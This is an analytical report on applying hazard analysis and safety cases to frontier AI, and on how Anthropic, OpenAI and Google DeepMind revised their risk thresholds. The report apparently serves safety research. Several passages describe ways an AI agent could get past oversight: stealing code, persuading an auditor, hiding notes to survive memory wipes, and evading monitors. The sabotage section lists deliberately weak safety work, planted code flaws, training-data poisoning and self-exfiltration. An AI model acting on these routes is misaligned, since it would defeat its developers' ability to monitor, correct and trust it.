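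The thresholds also leave some of the context vague. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* notes that a threshold for automated attacks may not specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model, so a developer could test without an expert and underestimate the risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, says it is still unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify.

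Some of these problems could be fixed now. Ziosi and colleagues class the neglect of tools, deployment settings and human behaviour as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning that people broadly agree on what to do but have not done it. They class another open problem, how far capability tests can inform decisions about risk, as a conflict with established risk management.

The objection about fixed uses is also weaker when a developer deploys a model inside its own company, because the developer knows which staff use the model, what tools it has and which systems it can change. Two studies have applied hazard analysis to this kind of internal deployment.

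### STPA and an agent that might steal code

Simon Mylius carried out the first of them during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) notes that developers describe finding hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but mention no systematic method. Mylius argues that without one, nobody can be very confident that a safety case covers every significant risk, because nobody can check how much the search covered.

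OpenAI has since written, in its May 2026 governance document, that it models systemic risks before deployment. It lists literature reviews, market analyses, expert consultation and incident investigations among its sources. This goes further than the accounts Mylius had, but the list does not show how OpenAI searches those sources.

Mylius applies all four stages of STPA to an AI agent that a developer uses internally to write code and run experiments. The agent can read and change files and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it can be trusted. The scenario comes from a safety-case sketch that Korbak and colleagues published in 2025, in which the danger is that the agent sends secret code out of the company.

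The analyst begins by defining the losses, the hazards and the boundary of the system. Mylius includes the whole company within the boundary, with its staff and monitoring software, but excludes the internet. The example covers one of six possible losses, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property, and one of 18 hazards from an assumed threat model, the agent transmitting sensitive data to outsiders. The analyst then restates the hazard as a safety constraint, in this case that the agent must not transmit such data to outsiders.

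The next stage is a map of control, which shows who or what can command each part of the system and what information comes back. In the example, a "blue team" of developers maintains the safeguards and can shut the agent down. A weaker but trusted model and a second copy of the untrusted agent both check the agent's work for anything suspicious, and a human auditor reviews what they flag. A layer of ordinary software passes tasks and results among them and wipes the agent's memory between tasks.

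The analyst then takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities: nobody gives the command when it is needed, someone gives it when it causes harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. Finally the analyst works out why each unsafe command might occur. Mylius follows four of them this far:

- The blue team detects an attempt to steal code but delays the shutdown, because the company wants to finish an important piece of research. The security staff lack the authority to insist.
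- A memory wipe fails because of a software bug. Nobody finds out, since nothing checks that the wipe worked.
- The agent persuades the human auditor that malicious code is trustworthy. This requires both an auditor who can be persuaded and a channel through which the agent can do it.
- The agent makes small changes to files that it is allowed to edit and uses them to store notes to itself, which survive the memory wipe.

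A conventional test could find the bug, but no test of the model's abilities would reveal the delayed shutdown, because all the software works and the failure comes from who has authority over whom. Mylius argues that the original safety case would be stronger if it dealt with such causes.

This criticism is fair, but it does not prove much about the method's merits. Korbak and colleagues did not mean their sketch to be exhaustive. Mylius did not have a second team analyse the same agent by ordinary discussion, so the study cannot show how many of these causes experienced staff would have thought of anyway. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could find them. The analysis also covers only the period when the agent is in use, and it assumes that developers have already built and tested the safeguards. It therefore does not cover the testing phase, which is when agents broke into Hugging Face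 in July 2026.

### Three methods for one coding agent

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) examines a similar case more broadly. Mylius concentrated on stolen code, while this paper focuses more on loss of control, which it defines as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the same family of methods to loss of control.

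Carlucci and colleagues studied a hypothetical laboratory based on public documents, mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI. They gave it a reasonable set of protections. These were security around the model's weights, automated monitoring, human review of code, sandboxes for at least some agents and a process for handling incidents. They then looked for what could still go wrong. They rejected fault trees and similar techniques because these trace harm to the failure of a part. They also decided against calculating probabilities because there has been no catastrophic loss of control from which to estimate them.

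They used three methods. In STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), analysts check a written description of how an organisation means to operate, looking for commands that nobody has the job of giving and decisions that get no feedback. STPA starts from the control structure, as in Mylius's study. FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method) deals with how small, ordinary variations in people's work can add up to harm when nothing has failed.

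STECA identified about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents are fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls, but much vaguer about who maintains the policies behind them. For example, they describe a list of commands that the agent may run without approval, but don't name anyone responsible for keeping it up to date. They also name no person or team for four important tasks: maintaining the policy on what the model may access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops, and reporting incidents to the regulator.

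Carlucci and colleagues also report that someone has the authority to expand a deployment but nobody has the matching authority to reduce it. Their own list of controls, however, includes a safety officer who can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when deciding how far to scale up. The list lacks a named person who can pull back a model already in use. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that such people may exist without appearing in public documents. OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 show that somebody there could stop work, at least on models in development.

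With FRAM they found four ways in which sound controls could decay:

- Staff relax several controls at once. They grant exceptions, prune alerts that have never caught anything and review more code in the same amount of time. Each change is reasonable, but all of them reduce the margin together.
- The company switches to a new model overnight while its monitors are still tuned to the old one.
- The agent writes more and more of the code, tests and documentation, until reviewers are judging its work against standards that it helped to set.
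- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and ends up confirming the explanation instead of checking the code independently.

The published frameworks do not prepare developers well for such problems. An evaluation before release describes one model on one date, but the decay happens over months and mostly among people. To detect it, an auditor would need operating figures such as the delay between an alert and a response, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the sandbox rules. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers publish summaries and show the details to an auditor in confidence.

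FRAM depends on watching people at work, but the study had only published descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately evaded its monitors would break that assumption, and such evasion is one of the dangers that worry developers most. The study dropped two of its initial patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the assumed protections and the other because it was an ordinary software problem.

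### A stop command that comes too late

One unsafe control action in the STPA part of the study is a stop command that reaches the agent after it has produced something harmful. Working through this example shows what a hazard analysis adds to a capability test.

The company could lose its intellectual property and control over its own code and infrastructure. The study links the late command to the hazard that safeguards do not match the abilities or independence of the model in use. Three constraints follow. The safeguards must match or exceed the model's abilities at all times. If they fall short, the company must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model. If the mismatch has already led to a loss, the company must halt the model, audit everything it did during the mismatch, repair the damage and keep the model off until someone has validated the safeguards.

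The study maps who controls what. A safety and security team oversees the software engineers and the agent, and the agent changes the company's code. The team can command a running copy of the agent to stop, and the analysts consider four ways this command could be unsafe. If the team does not give it while the agent is producing dangerous output, the harm continues. If the team gives it while the agent is working normally, it can interrupt a job halfway and corrupt files, for example. If the command comes too late, the harm has already happened. The fourth possibility, that the command lasts too long or ends too soon, does not apply.

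Suppose that at 10:00 the agent writes a change that accidentally gives outsiders access to a database. It finishes its task at 10:20. A colleague reads its confident explanation and approves the change, and an automated system deploys it at 10:35. The monitor has flagged the session, but nobody looks at the alert until 10:50. The reviewer agrees that the agent should stop and gets a manager's permission at 11:10. The stop command works, but by then the database has been open for 35 minutes. The times are invented, except for the half-hour between the end of the task and human review, which Carlucci and colleagues took from OpenAI's account of its monitoring.

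The study traces the late command to four general causes. The controls in the last column are illustrative.

| Cause | In this example | A possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Slow procedure | The person who sees the problem has to ask a manager | Let whoever is on duty stop the agent first and explain afterwards |
| Late information | The alert waits half an hour for a reader | Check the work while the agent is running, and slow the agent down if the checks fall behind |
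| Too much information | Routine alerts hide the important one | Limit the number of agents that each reviewer oversees |
| Harm that has already spread | The change is in operation before anyone can stop it | Hold every change until the monitor has assessed it |

Holding the change is the strongest of these, because overseers no longer have to act faster than the agent. A rule telling staff to respond faster would be the weakest, for the same reason that a rule about lowering a fuelled missile carefully would have been. The analysis also produces a requirement that people be able to notice and stop a dangerous change in less time than it needs to take effect, which an auditor could check by measuring both times.

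A capability test of the same agent might show that it can write code that exposes a database. That result should feed into the hazard analysis, since faster and more capable agents leave less time to intervene. But the result would be the same whether the team took one minute or 70 to stop the agent.

The example also shows how much the results depend on the analyst. One of the study's eight hazards is that the agent works faster than its overseers can detect problems and intervene. A stop command that comes too late seems to belong under that hazard, but the table links it to three others instead. Another team could reasonably have linked it to different hazards and ended up with different constraints at the top of its list. Carlucci and colleagues expect such variation and regard it as normal for qualitative methods. Writing down each judgement lets others challenge it, which is harder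 to do with the minutes of a workshop.

### Cost, and the missing proof

A practical objection is the amount of work STPA takes. A thorough analysis of even this simple arrangement produced about 250 loss scenarios, which were judged too detailed to use and grouped into 35 general types. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies cost, rather than doubt about the method's value, as the main limit on its use. Mylius replies that analysts can start with the worst losses and reuse much of the analysis for later models, and that language models could do some of the work.

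Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate their 250 scenarios and another copy of it to group them. They checked the results but warn that the model may have skewed which scenarios they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* presents a tool of this kind and applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards it identifies include a tampered description that steers the whole analysis and a report that goes out with unresolved errors. A developer that asked its newest model to analyse that model's own risks would also create one of the hazards on Carlucci and colleagues' list, an evaluation that the evaluated system can influence.

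Neither study shows that hazard analysis would have prevented an accident. Mylius analysed a hypothetical agent. Carlucci and colleagues write that they have not confirmed that any of their hazards occur in practice, and they decline to rank them because ranking requires incident histories and other figures that only developers have. The closest evidence of prevention comes from Google, which tried STPA on the reliability of its online services. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects. Google judged that the same analysis, done at the start, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. It is encouraging that the analysis took so little work, but Google made this judgement in hindsight, and the systems were not frontier models.

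Mylius proposes a small trial that would provide better evidence. One or two people at a developer would learn the method in a few weeks and apply it to a single threat model, with help from the staff who know the system. They would then compare the hazards they found with those the company had already found by its usual methods, and record how many hours each new one took to find.

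## Do safety cases bring the analysis forward to the design stage?

Safety cases could bring the analysis forward to the design stage, but the ones that frontier developers have published so far have not. In older industries, engineers start writing a safety case while designing the system and keep revising it until the system is retired. Anthropic has published several detailed arguments of this kind, but all concern models it had already trained, and most appeared after it had released the models. Its reports do include some things that capability thresholds lack, such as a list of routes to harm and the conditions under which the argument would no longer hold.

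### The parts of a safety case

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Other industries adopted them after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that following fixed design rules was enough. The developer has to explain why the system is safe, and reviewers start by assuming it is not.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketched a safety case for a general-purpose model. It has four parts:

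- Objective: the standard the system must meet. In the sketch, the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below one in ten million per year.
- Argument: smaller claims that together imply that the system meets the objective.
- Evidence: test results, expert judgements and records that support the claims.
- Scope: the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and with what safeguards. The sketch allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, after which the developer must write a new case.

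This objective includes a limit on probability, which the developers' frameworks lack, but Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use vaguer objectives or capability thresholds instead. Even then, developers have to justify the framework a safety case relies on by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release. The frameworks often omit this reasoning from harm to threshold.

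### An argument that a model is not capable enough

The simplest kind of safety case is an inability argument, which claims that a model could not cause a certain harm even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked one out for cyberattacks. Simplified, its claims are:

1. Releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk. This requires an acceptable risk in every area, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The list of areas must be complete, and the risks must still be acceptable when added together.
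2. The cyber risk is acceptable, both from familiar kinds of attack and from entirely new ones.
3. Familiar attacks pose no unacceptable risk. The developer lists "risk models", each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In one of them, a technical person who is not a security expert looks for flaws in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
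4. The model does badly on substitute tasks. These are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. One set tests the discovery of flaws and another tests their exploitation.
5. The exercises are good substitutes. They resemble the real task, and the pass mark matches what people at each level of skill can do.
6. The testers ran the exercises in the right ways, for example with the model working alone or with a person using its help.
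7. The low scores reflect low ability. The testers made no serious mistakes and got as much out of the model as they could, and the model did not deliberately underperform.

The developer decides which harms, attackers and targets to consider before testing begins at the fourth claim. A low test score therefore provides no evidence about attacks that were not listed. To address this, Goemans and colleagues add, at several steps, a supporting claim that the list is complete. For the list of risk areas, they suggest that developers use outside assessments or a hazard analysis such as STPA. This kind of safety case cannot replace a hazard analysis because it relies on one.

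They also suggest that developers can simplify the third claim by testing the easiest attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that the attacks easiest for people are also the easiest for a model.

Goemans and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to list entirely new kinds of attack in advance. For these attacks, the template's evidence consists of monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. This part of the argument is still fly-fix-fly, but with good preparation. Goemans and colleagues note that it could fail because the harm might happen faster than anyone can respond, or because a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot withdraw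 the model at all.

An inability argument also no longer holds once the model gains the ability. Buhl and colleagues expected this and listed three alternative arguments: that controls prevent the harm, that the model can be trusted not to cause it, or that other trustworthy AI systems have vouched for the model. None of these had well-established methods in 2024. OpenAI can no longer make an inability argument about Astra in cybersecurity, because it has declared the model Critical.

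### What the safety engineers find missing

The 2024 proposals ask for early work. Buhl and colleagues devote a page to building a safety case over a system's whole life. During development, staff would sketch the argument they will need, use it to choose safeguards such as filtering the training data, and look for gaps. After release, they would check the case's assumptions. If it relies on the model refusing a certain share of harmful requests, for instance, they would track the actual share. But Buhl and colleagues' main example is a model about to go on general release, and Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for release decisions.

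*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which researchers at the University of York published in March 2026, says the central fault of the proposals for AI safety cases is that they count a model as safe mainly because its developer examined it at the end of development and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe to use because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, and tests are only one part of the safety argument. The paper credits Buhl and colleagues with a brief discussion of the earlier stages and finds little elsewhere.

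The paper makes two other criticisms that bear on hazard analysis. One is that Goemans and colleagues' template supports its claim about new kinds of cyberattack with evidence but no argument. This omission matters because a monitoring plan shows what the developer would do about a new attack, but someone still has to argue that this would be enough.

The other criticism is about how hazardous events are defined. Misspecified goals, where training pushes a model towards something its designers did not quite intend, are a well-known hazard. The York researchers ask whether such a fault counts as a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides. A developer that looks only for catastrophes may miss smaller effects of the same fault that could have served as a warning.

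The paper proposes basing the safety case on an ordinary hazard analysis, with a hazard log and a named risk owner who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Its example covers two hazardous events: a model helping with weapons of mass destruction and a model hiding its real goals. For each event, the argument groups controls by whether they are applied during development, at release or afterwards, so a reader can see whether the developer did anything at the design stage.

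This structure is good, but the example shows how hard it is to fill in. For weapons, the paper traces the model's ability to its training data, concludes that the data is too vast for anyone to remove the danger completely by design, and moves on to training the model to refuse. Developers already do much the same. The paper also notes that even a tiny chance of human extinction would make the severity effectively infinite. It turns to a British principle that a risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, so the risk owner may stop when the cost of further precautions would grossly outweigh their benefit. But if the severity is infinite, it is hard to see how any cost could be high enough to justify stopping.

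### Anthropic's affirmative case

Anthropic's earlier policy included a promise close to a safety case, which the company described in a log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Once a model reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, roughly the ability to replace an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case". This had to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. This promise would not have brought the analysis forward to the design stage, because it applied only once a model had that ability.

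*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a practice exercise that assessed models already in public use. It covered evidence up to 20 August 2025, and Anthropic (2025) finalised the text on 26 October. Later, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, the company promised similar reports for all future frontier models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, because it was becoming harder to show that a model fell short of the threshold.

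The first model covered by that promise was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The argument rests on four claims:

1. Anthropic's current training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
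2. Tests and monitoring found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. Its limited ability to reason out of sight and carry out long plans makes ambitious sabotage very difficult under the existing monitoring and security.

Anthropic then applies these claims to eight routes to harm, including deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden flaws planted in code, poisoned training data for later models, and a model copying itself to an outside server. Each is a state that could lead to a catastrophe, so the list is much closer to a list of hazards in Leveson's sense than a capability threshold is. For each route, Anthropic estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the misbehaviour would be, and rates the strength of the obstacles to it.

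A model trying to copy itself and escape would need only a few suspicious actions, but they would be hard to carry out unnoticed. Anthropic relies moderately on its monitoring, the lack of any sign that the model is inclined to escape, and the limited damage it could do after escaping. It relies little on the extra security around the model's weights. It judges the overall risk of catastrophe from sabotage to be "very low but not negligible".

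The report also lists findings that would cast doubt on its argument for later models, such as that a model was trained on at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes, or that fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model is doing in a risky use. These conditions are easier to check than most of the promises in the safety frameworks.

Anthropic published the report on 10 February 2026, shortly after launching Opus 4.6. It had said at launch that the report was ready, so at least some of the analysis came before public release. But by the time Anthropic published the report, its staff were already using the model heavily, and the company expects a substantial fraction of the sabotage risk to come from this internal use.

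The report discusses design choices as evidence about a finished model. For example, Anthropic writes that it avoids very long or real-world training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. To check, it had Opus 4.5 score every reinforcement learning environment from 0 to 100 for such incentives, and none scored above 18. The report uses this scan to support the claim that training had probably gone well, but a similar scan could shape a model if staff ran it before training and changed the environments that scored badly.

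### What replaced the promise

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic dropped the affirmative case from its policy. Version 3.0 redefined the automated-research threshold and listed "a strong argument" that models will not commit serious sabotage among its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to follow this recommendation, but commits only to describing its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports.

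Anthropic had decided that Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, fell short of AI R&D-4, so the duty to write an affirmative case ended before any model triggered it. Anthropic had been meeting the same standard voluntarily, and the new reports cover more. In them, Anthropic must discuss every publicly deployed model, say whether the benefits justify the risks, and review changes in its practices. But they come out every three to six months, so they are not tied to a particular decision the way the affirmative case was tied to a threshold.

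The new timetable also allows analysis to come after a model is in use. When Anthropic determines that a model in internal use adds significant risk, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of it. The next Risk Report considers whether the decision to use the model internally still seems reasonable. Anthropic may accept the risk privately before use begins, as the American military standard would require, and its August report has a section on a review before internal deployment, but outsiders see the reasoning later.

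| Document | Published | Stage the model had reached |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report | October 2025 | In public use |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 10 February 2026 | In public use |
| First Risk Report | February 2026 | Opus 4.6 in public use |
| Update on Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Limited release in the same month |
| August Risk Report | 14 August 2026 | Mythos 5 released, a newer model still unreleased |

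The later documents do look more closely at training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview has sections on evaluating the training environments, monitoring the training data and trying to defeat that monitoring. The August report also covers Model 2, an unreleased system more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic published this analysis before releasing Model 2 but after training it, so the analysis could only affect the design of later models.

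The August report also changed Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the company now rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour as low instead of very low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". A safety case should change after an incident, but raising the rating without abandoning the arguments suggests that Anthropic had come to trust them less.

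*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that one of those incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic did not discover it until August, so it was missing from the evidence for the February report. The model had been told that it was in a simulation, and the incident is weak evidence of hidden goals. But it shows that a developer can build a careful argument on an incomplete record of what its model has done. None of the eight routes describes a test that accidentally gives a model access to other people's systems, either.

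OpenAI's capability and safeguards reports come before the release decision, earlier than most of Anthropic's, but they too describe a model that already exists. OpenAI assessed Astra while it was still in development, and the assessment affected the model's schedule and security. The assessment therefore passes the test of whether an analysis changes anything, but the changes came after Astra had acquired the dangerous abilities and did not remove them.

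### Writing towards a conclusion

People who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe, and they may look for evidence that supports that conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* uses the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm what someone has already decided. Buhl and colleagues cite critics, including Leveson, who warn that safety cases can give false assurance. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead testers using their own template to choose tasks at which the model does badly.

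Timing makes this worse, because withdrawing a model from sale costs more than delaying its release, and Anthropic was defending a model that customers were already using. Its conclusion may still be right, and the company did admit awkward facts, including that it had not tested its automatic monitors from end to end.

One remedy is to write down the ways the argument could fail. Goemans and colleagues call these "defeaters" and attach them to particular claims. Another is to divide the work, so that different people write the case, attack it and make the decision. Anthropic has an internal stress-testing team for this purpose. Buhl and colleagues also recommend outside review, which METR has tried on several of Anthropic's reports.

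In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the overall conclusion about Opus 4.6 but found parts of the reasoning weak. METR was uncertain about the third claim, that the model could not hide dangerous goals, partly because the model might have recognised that it was being tested. It thought Anthropic had little evidence for the limits of the model's abilities, since the main source was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had also not said, even roughly, how much misbehaviour would count against its claims, which makes it hard for any finding to overturn them.

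METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Part of the support for the safety case therefore came from operating the system. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it could not have existed before release, when a safety case is most useful.

METR's comments led Anthropic to plan changes to the text of its report. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), a later review of the first Risk Report, METR again questioned the use of a staff survey and objected that the argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. These comments are useful for correcting the argument, but reviewers would have to be involved much earlier to correct a design.

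They would also need to be independent and well informed. Anthropic's version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model capable of dramatically speeding up research and omits important information from the public version. Anthropic promises those reviewers that they can publish anything that is not confidential. Since April 2026, the company's oversight trust has been able to request other reviews and must approve the choice of reviewers.

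The review of the August report had weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the reviewers worked from the report alone and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The model may have found things that people missed, but its review was not independent because it was one of the models whose risks the report assessed.

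Preparing for outside review has already helped Anthropic find one incident. The company's own search for incidents had missed a set of test transcripts. Its staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and that was how they found the January break-in.

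## Why have the thresholds been rewritten, and when?

Developers have mostly relaxed a rule when a model was getting close to it, when a release was near, or when they decided it would be too burdensome to keep. They have also added thresholds, usually for abilities that no model had yet. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave an accident as a reason for any revision it made up to July 2026.

A threshold is the level of ability that triggers a developer's safeguards, and a developer can change either one without changing the other. Developers have also changed how often they test and what counts as passing.

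Until 2026 Anthropic organised its rules around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are packages of safeguards. ASL-2 covered its early models. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

| Date | Developer | Thresholds | Safeguards and testing | Likeliest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
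| October 2024 | Anthropic | Self-copying no longer triggers ASL-3; AI research added | Test interval doubled; fixed safety buffer dropped | Missed deadline; experience with tests; better threat model |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Deceptive models added | Recommended security for each threshold | Better threat model |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | New weapons threshold; research threshold split | Promise to define the next level's tests dropped | Better threat model |
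| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion dropped; four levels cut to two | Release limit replaced; competitor clause added | Competition; better threat model |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | No change | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Approaching release |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation added | More on misaligned models | Better threat model |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Research thresholds merged; sabotage added | Pause commitment dropped | Cost and competition; unclear test results |
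| April 2026 | Anthropic | Research threshold clarified | No major change | Readers' comments |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Lower levels added for less severe risks | More on governance | Better threat model |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Threshold for novel weapons revised | Rules on updates between reports refined | Better threat model |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Separate legal framework with a lower bar for harm | Tied to legal duties | New laws |
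| July 2026 | Anthropic | Research threshold narrowed | Fewer staff guaranteed the unredacted reports | Models nearing the threshold |

The last column is a judgement, because companies rarely give only one reason for a change. The reason they give most often is a better understanding of the threat.

### A missed deadline

Anthropic's 2023 policy required a full round of tests at least every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the extra days had produced better tests, and that the three-month cycle had pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods. A model would still trigger a new round if it had four times the last tested model's "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms.

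The delay hardly mattered, but Anthropic found more serious shortfalls in the same review. Some of its tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to show the sixfold safety buffer the policy required between the tested model and the danger level. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

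Anthropic then replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates, because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one. Staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. These are reasonable objections to fixed tests but less convincing ones to a fixed buffer, since engineers usually add a buffer because they are unsure of their measurements.

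The October revision also changed the thresholds. Under the first policy, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen this threshold while still working out what the threats were, and that the ability, at the level first described, did not justify ASL-3. Anthropic would now respond to such a model with more tests and faster preparation. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. Both changes look like ordinary improvements to a threat model.

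In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state to develop weapons, and split its research threshold into two levels. But it also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had a model at the level below. Under that promise, it would have needed tests for ASL-4 less than two months later, when it activated ASL-3 protections. Anthropic said it made the change because dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels. It promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

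### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to protect its model weights against. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

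Anthropic argued that the threats behind ASL-3 did not require protection against these people. For chemical and biological weapons, the danger was that many users would reach an unguarded model, more likely through a jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they barely affected this risk. For automated research, the worry was that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which it could do without being stolen.

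The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed this reasoning and worried about the timing. The exclusion covered employees with access to "systems that process model weights", and Greenblatt pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many people that was. It might be a large share of the technical staff if it included anyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is not secure against its own staff may not be secure against outsiders either. Greenblatt added that a model stolen for commercial reasons could then spread to people who wanted weapons.

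The concern about timing was that Anthropic might have broken its own rule. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it. If the security it had ready satisfied the new standard but not the old one, Anthropic would have been out of compliance until it changed the text. Greenblatt listed several other possibilities:

- Anthropic had met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up.
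- It had deleted every copy of the weights outside secure storage until the new rule took effect.
- A late security review had found a weakness, and the company had covered it with temporary measures until the change.
- Anthropic had decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 only after changing the rule. This would have kept it in compliance, but the decision would then have come at most eight days before release, and Greenblatt hoped that this was not the explanation.

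Greenblatt did not think the immediate danger was large, and credited Anthropic with publishing and explaining the change. Greenblatt also thought other companies had made weaker security commitments.

A later account from inside the company makes an innocent explanation more plausible. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that staff were confused about what ASL-3 security meant. Some colleagues thought the goal was to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought sophisticated insiders were outside its scope. Karnofsky considers the broader goal unrealistic in the time available and thinks Anthropic probably met the narrower one.

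This suggests that Anthropic had an ambiguous requirement and chose the version it could meet just before the requirement took effect, though it does not settle whether the company ever broke the rule. The official explanation was about threats, but Karnofsky's recollection is also about what was achievable. Both can be true, but the argument about threats would have been easier to trust if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

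### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained this commitment.

The commitment in earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had an escape clause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could do so if a competitor passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and many people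 believed the commitment was unconditional.

Before Version 3.0, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it begins with more modest requirements and raises them only in certain cases. The main safeguard it gave up was a future one, security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, which became a recommendation for the whole industry. It did not lower any safeguard already in place. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its list, as well as its references to cyber operations, without explaining why. Cyber operations had never been a formal category, only a capability under "active assessment".

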